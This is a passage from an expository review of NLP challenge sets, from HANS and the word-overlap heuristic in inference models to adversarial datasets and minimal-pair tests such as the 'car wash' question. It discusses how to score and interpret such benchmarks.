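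However, only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise, so a model gains little from learning a rule that applies only to such pairs. It more likely learns from the whole dataset that entailment becomes more probable as word overlap increases. HANS tests this tendency on pairs where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

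### Templates and controls

McCoy and colleagues generated the items from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]", producing pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has ten templates, and "entailment" is the correct label for five of them and the wrong label for the other five. Each template has 1,000 items, which makes 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all, half of them conflict items.

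The heuristics are nested, so an item could easily test two at once. The researchers therefore made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap items was an unbroken run of words from the premise, and that no hypothesis in the subsequence items was a complete grammatical unit in the premise.

The researchers added two other controls. First, they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that "The lawyer visited the doctors" is as believable as "The doctors visited the lawyer". Otherwise, a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" without using the premise, because books do not read. Second, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the templates need. To recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", for example, a model must have learned that a clause can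 follow "believed".

Templates make such controls possible, and the same items are hard to get in other ways. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an automatic system for rewriting MNLI pairs. Even when the instructions concerned word overlap, at most 2.1% of its accepted rewrites combined full overlap with non-entailment. But templates provide little variety. The 15,000 conflict items in HANS come from only 15 templates, so a score based on 1,000 items precisely measures performance on one sentence type but gives little information about others.

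### What the models got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older networks, all trained on MNLI. One older network ignored word order, another read the words in sequence, and the third received a grammatical analysis of each sentence. All four models were almost always right when the heuristics gave the right answer, but they mostly scored under 10% on the conflict items.

BERT's accuracy on the conflict items varied with sentence structure. It was right on 39% of the items with conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists", and on none of the items where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

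The 39% overstates how well BERT did on conjunctions, because BERT also answered "entailment" less often on them when that answer was correct. A fairer measure is discrimination, which is how much more often the model answers "entailment" when that answer is correct than when it is wrong. It equals the accuracy on entailed items plus the accuracy on non-entailed items, minus 100. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that cannot tell the two kinds of item apart scores 0.

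| Sentence type | Conflict item | Entailed items right | Conflict items right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause after "because", "unless" etc. | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Clause after a verb | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker" | 99% | 22% | 21 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 77% | 39% | 16 |
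| Adverb | "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | 100% | 8% | 8 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 100% | 0% | 0 |

BERT evidently made some use of the difference between "because" and "unless", but almost none of the difference between "certainly" and "probably". It is therefore accurate to say that BERT follows the overlap heuristic for passives, but too crude to say so for subordinate clauses.

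### Training on similar items

To test whether the training data caused the failures, the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like items, none of them in HANS itself, to MNLI and retrained the models. All the models then did very well on HANS except the one that ignores word order, which cannot solve some of the sentence types. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. So BERT could learn the distinctions, but it had not learned to apply them from MNLI alone.

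The models might have memorised the templates, so the researchers also retrained them without some sentence types and tested them on those types. BERT got 100% of the subject-object swaps right without having trained on any. With both kinds of adverb left out of training, it scored 84% on the "probably" type and 96% on the "certainly" type.

Other results suggest that BERT had replaced one crude rule with another. When the training data left out clauses after "because" and "unless", BERT's accuracy on the conflict items of that type rose from 50% to 100%, but its accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 100% to 3%. It now answered "non-entailment" to nearly every item of this type. Its discrimination fell from 50 to 3, which a test containing only conflict items would not have shown.

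### Other explanations of a low score

McCoy and colleagues reason that a model that follows the heuristics must fail the conflict items. The models did fail them, but the failures could have other causes.

One possibility is that the model generally prefers the answer "entailment". Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times and found that it answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS items. It cannot have had this preference on all inputs, because it also scored 84% on MNLI, where most pairs have a different label. Something about HANS items must trigger the answer, which could be the overlap or the short, simple sentences about senators and doctors. HANS cannot separate these explanations, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from the premise. Separating them requires control items in the same style with a new word in the hypothesis,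 such as the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The doctors visited the banker". A model that answers "entailment" to those as well is not relying on overlap. The best evidence for overlap comes from ordinary MNLI pairs. When Ravuru and Srivastava reduced the overlap in these pairs, BERT's probability of "entailment" fell.

Differences in answer preference can also make one model look much better than another. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave HANS items to general-purpose models in a prompt, in some cases with three worked examples from MNLI. These are some of their results on the lexical overlap items, with the discrimination calculated from them:

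| Model | Examples in prompt | Entailed items right | Conflict items right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 96.7% | 100.0% | 97 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 69.5% | 83.8% | 53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three | 93.3% | 38.7% | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 53.9% | 96.2% | 50 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | none | 99.0% | 42.2% | 41 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | none | 66.9% | 40.7% | 8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | three | 100.0% | 3.6% | 4 |

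Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-Chat-13B are similarly able to tell the two kinds of item apart. Mistral-7B appears far more robust on the conflict items alone, mainly because it tended to answer "non-entailment" while the LLaMA model tended to answer "entailment". The three examples cut LLaMA2-Chat-70B's score on the conflict items from 41% to under 4%, but it could barely tell the two kinds of item apart with or without them.

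Unfamiliar sentences are another possible cause. Some of the templates are hard even for people, who misread sentences like "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived". Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, got 76% of a sample of HANS items right, and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so difficulty does not by itself make readers favor the answer "entailment". The 76% may overstate the average worker's accuracy, since the researchers discarded 105 of 200 participants for mistakes on very easy control items. Retraining on HANS-like items does not settle whether unfamiliarity was the problem, because the added items both made the sentences familiar and contradicted the heuristic.

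The scoring might also explain the failures. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, whereas the models choose among three. McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%. It answers "entailment" even though the two non-entailment labels total 60%. The researchers tried adding those two probabilities together, but this made little difference because the models almost always put more than half the probability on one label. They also retrained BERT with only two labels, and it still scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the conflict items for the three heuristics. The scoring therefore does not explain the failures, but it does raise chance accuracy on the conflict items from 50% to 67% for a model that picks one of three labels at random.

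### Variation between training runs

The first HANS results came from one trained copy of each model. McCoy and colleagues later fine-tuned BERT 100 times and showed how little can be learned from one copy. The runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. Pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI items on average, but accuracy on the conflict items for lexical overlap ranged from 5% to 55% across runs.

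| Conflict items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| All subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

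The original paper's 0% on subject-object swaps was thus unusually low for BERT, while its 0% on passives was typical. "BERT fails on passives" holds for all 100 copies, but "BERT ignores who did what to whom" is true of some and much less true of others.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that chance decides which one a training run reaches. In support, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence that the copies that did relatively well on lexical overlap items and those that failed occupy separate regions of low training error.

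This variation makes it hard to compare training methods using only a few runs of each. Across the 100 runs, accuracy on the lexical overlap conflict items had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Researchers in this area commonly train each method three times. If two methods get three runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 12 × √(2/3), or about 10 points. With so few runs, the difference has to reach about 27 points to be significant at the 5% level.

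### Later models

Stronger pretraining raised the scores. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI three times, and it averaged 74.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT. RoBERTa got 81% of the lexical overlap conflict items right, but only 30% of the subsequence ones and 41% of the constituent ones. It mostly avoided treating sentences as unordered collections of words, but it still usually accepted a hypothesis copied from one continuous stretch of the premise.

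Larger models have the same weakness when they are fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models trained this way got 39% and 45% of the conflict items right. The paper's own training method raised those figures to 48% and 50%.

Models that receive the task in a prompt do better, though their scores depend heavily on the set-up. In Yuan and colleagues' test without examples, GPT-4 scored about 90%, averaged over the three heuristics and both labels. *C2PO* (2025) reports 65.1% for GPT-4, with prompts from a different source. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a plain yes or no, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its HANS score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

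A high score on HANS does not prove that a model follows the correct rule, because other heuristics may pass the test too. *C2PO* also reports that a model trained to avoid bias shortcuts scored 99.6% on HANS but only 65.9% on MNLI, where GPT-4 scored 80.1%. Min and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt. Its score rose from 82% to 87% on HANS and fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. They attribute both changes to the graphs, which exaggerate small differences in wording and so encourage the answer "no". On HANS, GPT-4o gave 1,759 more "no" answers and got about 1,500 more items right, so most of the extra "no" answers must have been correct. On MNLI, where two sentences can mean the same thing in very different words, the same tendency lowered the score.

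Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) deliberately produced this kind of substitution in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*. They planted two cues in a dataset about synonyms and antonyms, and trained BERT with a method that discourages it from using one of them. They then measured how often BERT's answer agreed with each cue, where 50% means that the cue has no influence. Agreement with the discouraged cue fell from 90% to 49%, but agreement with the other cue rose from 75% to almost 100%. Accuracy on items without either cue stayed at 67% to 68%, so BERT was no better at recognising synonyms, although a challenge set for the discouraged cue would have shown that bias as fully removed.

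### Adding distracting text

Researchers can also make test items by adding text to existing ones without changing the right answer. Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) introduced the best-known version, which tested models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer from the passage was John Elway. When the researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

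*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) adds a distracting sentence to each passage that a model is questioned on. The test targets a heuristic that *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) describes as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To write each sentence, a program changed the names, numbers and key words of the question so that it was about something else. The program then invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement, and crowd workers corrected the grammar. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%.

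Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on inference. To test the heuristic "if the hypothesis contains a negation, answer contradiction", they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of MNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Part of this drop probably comes from the strangeness of the additions rather than the negation, since accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they added phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", five times over. The rest of the drop can be attributed to the heuristic only if the new wrong answers are mostly "contradiction", the error the heuristic predicts.

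The right answer also has to stay the same, and it is easy to change by accident. One of the added phrases was "and history never change", which is ungrammatical and arguably false. If a hypothesis follows from the premise, adding a false statement to it means it no longer does.

### Items selected because a model fails them

Nie, Williams and colleagues built *Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI (2020), without choosing a heuristic in advance. They gave people a passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Other people then checked the label. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and that passed this check. The collection ran in three rounds, the first against BERT and the other two against versions of RoBERTa.

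Automatic filtering achieves a similar result without new writing. Le Bras and colleagues, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), trained many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and removed the items they could easily predict. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after filtering. Filtering weakens known heuristics, but some of the pattern may survive. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports how well word overlap alone predicts the labels. This heuristic's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% before filtering. After filtering, it was 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard version, and entailed pairs still had the highest average overlap.

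Scores are hard to interpret when test items are chosen because a particular model got them wrong. Suppose two equally good models each get a random 10% of items wrong. If a researcher keeps only the items the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% and the second about 90%. This difference comes from the selection and is not evidence about either model's rules.

Selecting items on which a model disagrees with the label also raises the share of wrong labels. If 50 of 1,000 items are mislabeled and a model gives the truly correct answer 90% of the time, it will disagree with the label on about 95 of the 950 correctly labeled items and at least 45 of the 50 mislabeled ones. Nearly a third of the items in a set built from these disagreements would be mislabeled, which is why ANLI needed the second group of people.

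In Ravuru and Srivastava's results, each model did worse on the ANLI items chosen to defeat a model of its own type, which appears to be a selection effect. After training meant to reduce reliance on known cues, their BERT scored 22.9% on the first round, which Nie and colleagues had collected against BERT, and 28.4% on the second, collected against RoBERTa. Their RoBERTa scored 31.8% on the first round and 27.4% on the second. All four scores are below the 33% expected from guessing.

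*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) raises a broader objection. Selecting items that one model gets wrong can remove the parts of the task that the model already handles well, so the resulting set no longer represents the task. Defenders of adversarial collection can reply that errors on carefully checked items still reveal weaknesses, which is enough if that is the aim. Dataset builders can also change the model between rounds, as Nie and colleagues did.

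Another reply is that ANLI remains harder than MNLI for most models that were not used to collect it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) reported scores of 75.2% on ANLI and 88.9% on MNLI for Qwen3.8-27B, and 71.4% and 81.5% for GPT-4o. The exception was Grok 4.7, the only model allowed to reason before answering, which scored 77.9% on ANLI and 71.8% on MNLI, though on only 400 items per task. ANLI's difficulty is therefore not due only to mistakes specific to BERT and RoBERTa.

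Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then asked why MNLI is easier. They deleted all the nouns from the items and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage on MNLI, so it still chose the right one of three labels about 73% of the time without seeing any nouns. Across the systems that answer without reasoning first, R ranged from 36% to 72% on MNLI and from 14% to 29% on ANLI. Deleting words also pushed some models towards one answer, so where possible the researchers subtracted each label's average score before picking the highest. This correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

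MNLI and ANLI differ in many ways, including the length and source of their passages, so this comparison alone does not show that surface cues are responsible. The researchers therefore had two language models write two sets of new hypotheses for recent sentences from Wikipedia. One set followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other followed instructions that ruled out known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which everyone agreed, 168 in the MNLI style and 148 without the cues. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight general-purpose models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items. When they instead deleted function words such as "not", the pattern reversed. This is much stronger evidence that the models use those cues than a low score on ANLI could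 be, because the researchers chose in advance which cues would differ between the two sets.

### A checklist for judging a challenge set

1. The description of the heuristic is exact enough to determine its answer on every item, and on the conflict items that answer is wrong.
2. People who did not write the items agree on the right answers, including for the hardest sentence types.
3. The set contains similar items on which the heuristic is right, and the results give both accuracies, so that readers can see whether the model merely prefers one answer.
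4. Control items in the same style lack the cue but have the same right answer as the conflict items. A model that fails these too has some other problem.
5. No other simple rule passes the test. Minimal pairs, which differ by one small edit that reverses the right answer, make this easier to ensure.
6. The items cover many sentence types, and the paper gives the number of templates and the score for each.
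7. The words and constructions are familiar to the model from its training data.
8. The stated level of chance takes account of any merging of labels.
9. The results come from several training runs of a fine-tuned model, or several wordings of the prompt for a general-purpose one.
10. If a model helped to select the items, the paper names it, and nobody compares its score directly with the scores of other models.

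## Pairing test items so that a second heuristic cannot pass

A model that always answers "non-entailment" gets every conflict item in HANS right without following the correct rule. One remedy is to pair each item with a nearly identical one whose correct answer is the opposite, so that a model with a fixed preference for one answer cannot get both right.

Two papers from 2020 made this design popular in language research. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton) had crowd workers edit film reviews and inference pairs just enough to change the label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues) had experts make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The simplest contrast set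 is a minimal pair, which has two versions with opposite right answers. Both versions have almost the same length, topic and vocabulary, so those features cannot explain why a model answers them differently.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

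In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. Eleven answered "drive" on the first try, but only five did so in all ten repeats, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who got the same two options, 71.5% chose driving.

Some of the right answers came with reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar model output "drive" with the justification that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, its output contained the same justification but concluded "walk" every time.

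The car wash question is a conflict item for the heuristic "if the place is near, walk", but a model that always recommends driving also gets it right. To detect such a model, Li and colleagues change the errand so that the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the better answer. Only a model that takes the car into account will switch from driving to walking.

Two other collections from 2026 have no matching questions without a catch, so a model that looked for a trick in every question would have an advantage. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 trick questions. Five of them are about objects that have to come along, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock where the user's boat will be repaired. Eight models averaged 40% on those five. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as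 carrying water in a slotted spoon, selected partly because a strong model had failed them. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases.

### Scoring both versions

In each of Li and colleagues' scenarios there is a choice between two actions. The constraint-heavy action (driving) is right in the Active version, where the hidden constraint applies. The action that the cue suggests (walking) is right in the Removed version. Let p_A be the probability that the model picks the constraint-heavy action in the Active version, and p_R the probability that it picks the same action in the Removed version. Then:

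- selectivity: S = p_A − p_R
- over-activation, or applying the constraint where it is absent: p_R
- under-activation, or missing the constraint where it applies: 1 − p_A
- balanced accuracy: ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = ½(1 + S)

A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. Selectivity is the same subtraction as the HANS discrimination score in the previous section, but here each item in one version has a counterpart in the other.

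A one-sided test, with Active items only, measures p_A. To see how far that differs from the paired score, subtract the balanced accuracy:

p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½(p_A + p_R − 1) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)].

The last expression is half the amount by which over-activation exceeds under-activation. One-sided accuracy is therefore too high for a model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, and too low for one that misses them more often.

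In a later test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the constraint-heavy action in every Active trial, but also in 18.4% of the Removed trials, where that choice counts as an error. Its one-sided accuracy, which uses only the Active trials, is 1.00, while its balanced accuracy is ½(1.00 + 0.816) = 0.908.

Balanced accuracy gives both errors equal weight, although one is worse for the user. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, but a user who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. The score is meant to test whether the answer depends on the constraint, but a company choosing a model to give advice might reasonably weight the errors differently.

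### Varying the distance

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can also vary the strength of the cue. Li and colleagues did this with the seven models whose "walk" and "drive" margins the first section described. They put 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, into questions about the car wash, where driving is always right, and into questions about going out for coffee, where the right answer depends on the distance. They computed the margin at each distance before the model wrote anything.

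They compared two hypotheses. If the constraint decides the answer, the car-wash margin should be negative at every distance, and the curve should be flat. If the constraint is only one influence among several, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower by some shift δ:

margin for car wash at distance d ≈ margin for coffee at distance d + δ.

| Model | Average shift | Correlation of curves | Margin at 10 m, coffee | Margin at 10 m, car wash | First distance favouring "drive", coffee | First distance favouring "drive", car wash |
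|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −10.1 | 0.97 | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.9 | 0.97 | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | −7.1 | 0.80 | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.9 | 0.96 | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −2.4 | 0.96 | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.0 | 0.94 | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | 0.92 | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

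None of the car-wash curves was flat. In six models, the preference for walking weakened with distance and changed to a preference for driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The researchers repeated the test with a petrol station and a tyre shop. The correlation with the coffee curve was at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and scenario.

The formula suggests that GPT-OSS-120B looks like the one model that understood the original question, favouring driving at every distance, because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. That preference is only +0.9 even when the coffee shop is 10 metres away. Adding the average shift of −2.5 gives −1.6, close to the measured −2.1. GPT-OSS-20B has a similar shift but gets the question wrong because it starts from a stronger preference for walking.

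"A distance preference plus a constant shift" is thus a useful short description of the model, though a rough one. The shift is less constant than the high correlations suggest. The two curves of Qwen3-8B are 8.8 apart at 10 metres but 4.9 apart on average, and those of Qwen3-4B are 13.9 apart at 10 metres but 10.1 apart on average. For the other five models, the gap at 10 metres is within 1.3 of the average. A high correlation doesn't show that the gap is constant, because two curves can correlate perfectly even if one falls twice as steeply as the other.

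It is also unclear how much of the shift the constraint causes. The coffee questions differ from the car-wash questions in other ways, and the word "car" alone may make "drive" more probable. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the goal in the car-wash question, in one variant with buying a coffee. This changed the margin less than replacing the distance did, and not always in the same direction. A gift-card question asked at all 14 distances would have been a better control.

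Flatness is also a strict standard. Someone who understands the problem perfectly may still feel surer about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres, because at 10 kilometres there are two reasons to drive. A curve that slopes but stays below zero gives the right answer everywhere. When the researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, five of six models were right at every price. When they varied the distance over which the user had to carry a heavy purchase, four of six were right at every distance. In both cases, the curves had slopes similar to those of their controls.

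Li and colleagues are right to limit their claims to behaviour, because a network can produce a curve that looks like a sum of two terms without computing either term separately. But they depart from this limit when they write of GPT-OSS-120B that "the computation is of the same kind" as in the other models, which the curves cannot establish.

The curves may not predict what the same model writes in normal use. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres, but it answered "drive" once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, where the distance was 50 metres and the models gave reasons with their answers.

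### Five hundred prompts

To find out how widespread such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts that can be given to any chat model. They combined four kinds of tempting cue (a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a fitting name) with five kinds of hidden constraint. The set includes 142 conflict items and 141 rewrites without the constraint. Most of the other prompts vary the strength of the cue or how openly the prompt states the constraint. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers. Two people regraded 300 answers and agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time on average.

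| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy on conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | the car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural: a step or time window is not met | the shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the service is not on offer there | tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means cannot do the job | carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
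| Validity: a precondition fails | driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The 14 models averaged 84.2% on the conflict items, so the description "the model ignores hidden constraints" is much too broad. Presence was the hardest kind of constraint for 12 of them, and Llama 4 Scout got only 29.4% of the presence items right. The description "the model often fails to account for an object that has to come along" fits most of the models. Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue, as in the distance tests. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

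Average accuracy was lower on the rewrites without the constraint than on the conflict items, at 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse. This suggests that some of the right answers on conflict items came from a general preference for the cautious action. But the rewrites changed too much besides the constraint to prove this. One replaced a car that needed washing before a road trip with a gift card for a friend's birthday, and dropped the mention of the user's apartment. The two versions of an item differed in length by ten words on average.

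### One hundred validated pairs

For their third study, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 true minimal pairs. The two items in each pair have the same goal, question and two options, and their lengths differ by at most two words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint because a person can carry a lamp.

Claude drafted the texts, and human raters determined the right answers. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario within a round. To qualify, a scenario needed at least four of the five raters to agree on the action in each version, and two auditors to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The raters also had to be reasonably confident and find the text natural enough. After seeing the ratings but before testing any model, the researchers lowered the naturalness threshold from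 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, because a threshold of 4 would have excluded every scenario. They also dropped scenarios with a doubtful constraint, such as one that assumed household bleach could not chlorinate a pool.

Using people for this step is expensive, so Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether language models could replace them. They used pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. On an English set, the models' choices of the better sentence agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label the majority rejected, compared with 47% for a single person.

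The model validators' mistakes also made the test easier. Tang and Qu scored ten small open models on an English and a French set, using only pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs their main model validator would have removed than on those it would have kept. Removing all the pairs it flagged raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. A benchmark builder who relied on this validator would lose many of the items that people get right but models get wrong.

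Li and colleagues' human raters picked the constraint-heavy action in 96.5% of Active ratings and 9.8% of Removed ratings, a selectivity of 0.867. This human score is biased upward because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep. Ten models then answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank by p_A | Rank by balanced accuracy |
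|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 8 | 7 |
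| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so one-sided accuracy was too high for every model, by a statistically significant 4 to 11 points. The new order at the top is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for selectivity overlap (0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6).

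If a model answers each version consistently, its selectivity is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. Pairs on which it picks the constraint-heavy action in both versions, or in neither, contribute equally to p_A and p_R and so cancel out. The models almost never got both versions wrong, so their selectivity is close to the share of pairs they got fully right. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, got 81 of the 100 pairs fully right and picked the constraint-heavy action in both versions of the other 19.

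Models with similar selectivity can fail in different ways. GPT-5.4 solved 63 pairs and GPT-OSS-120B solved 66. GPT-5.4 over-applied the constraint in 29 pairs and missed it in 8, while GPT-OSS-120B over-applied it in 19 and missed it in 14. A description of either model should give both failure counts.

The car-wash type of failure persisted. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for presence constraints and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When the user wanted new tyres fitted across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence item right in the Active version. Over-activation was similar for presence constraints (0.19) and the other kinds (0.21 to 0.28).

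The researchers also tested whether the models did better when the prompt stated the constraint, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. As a control, they added an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's grey cover. Compared with the control, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, so the gains came from the meaning or wording of the added text, not just from a longer prompt.

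Minimal pairs rule out a fixed preference, but not every heuristic. A model could solve the couch and lamp pair because "couch" often occurs near "truck" or "van" in its training data, regardless of whether anyone can carry a couch. A second pair can test for this by making the same edit where it should not matter, for example when the user only wants to go and look at the item. A model that relied on the word "couch" would still choose the vehicle.

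### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "walk" in all 20 trials of the bare car-wash question. When Jo told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, a scheme known as STAR, it answered "drive" in 17 of 20 trials. When Jo instead gave it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it answered correctly only six times.

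Jo suggests that STAR works because the model has to write down the goal before it answers. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. This fits the explanation, but Jo tested only the version of the question where driving is the right answer. A prompt that made the model more likely to recommend driving would have produced the same score.

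The improvement also did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo used the same instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. The score dropped to 0 and 6 out of 20 when the instructions were placed inside two versions of a 60-line prompt from a commercial interview-coaching product. The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which Jo thinks made the model answer before it had reasoned. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

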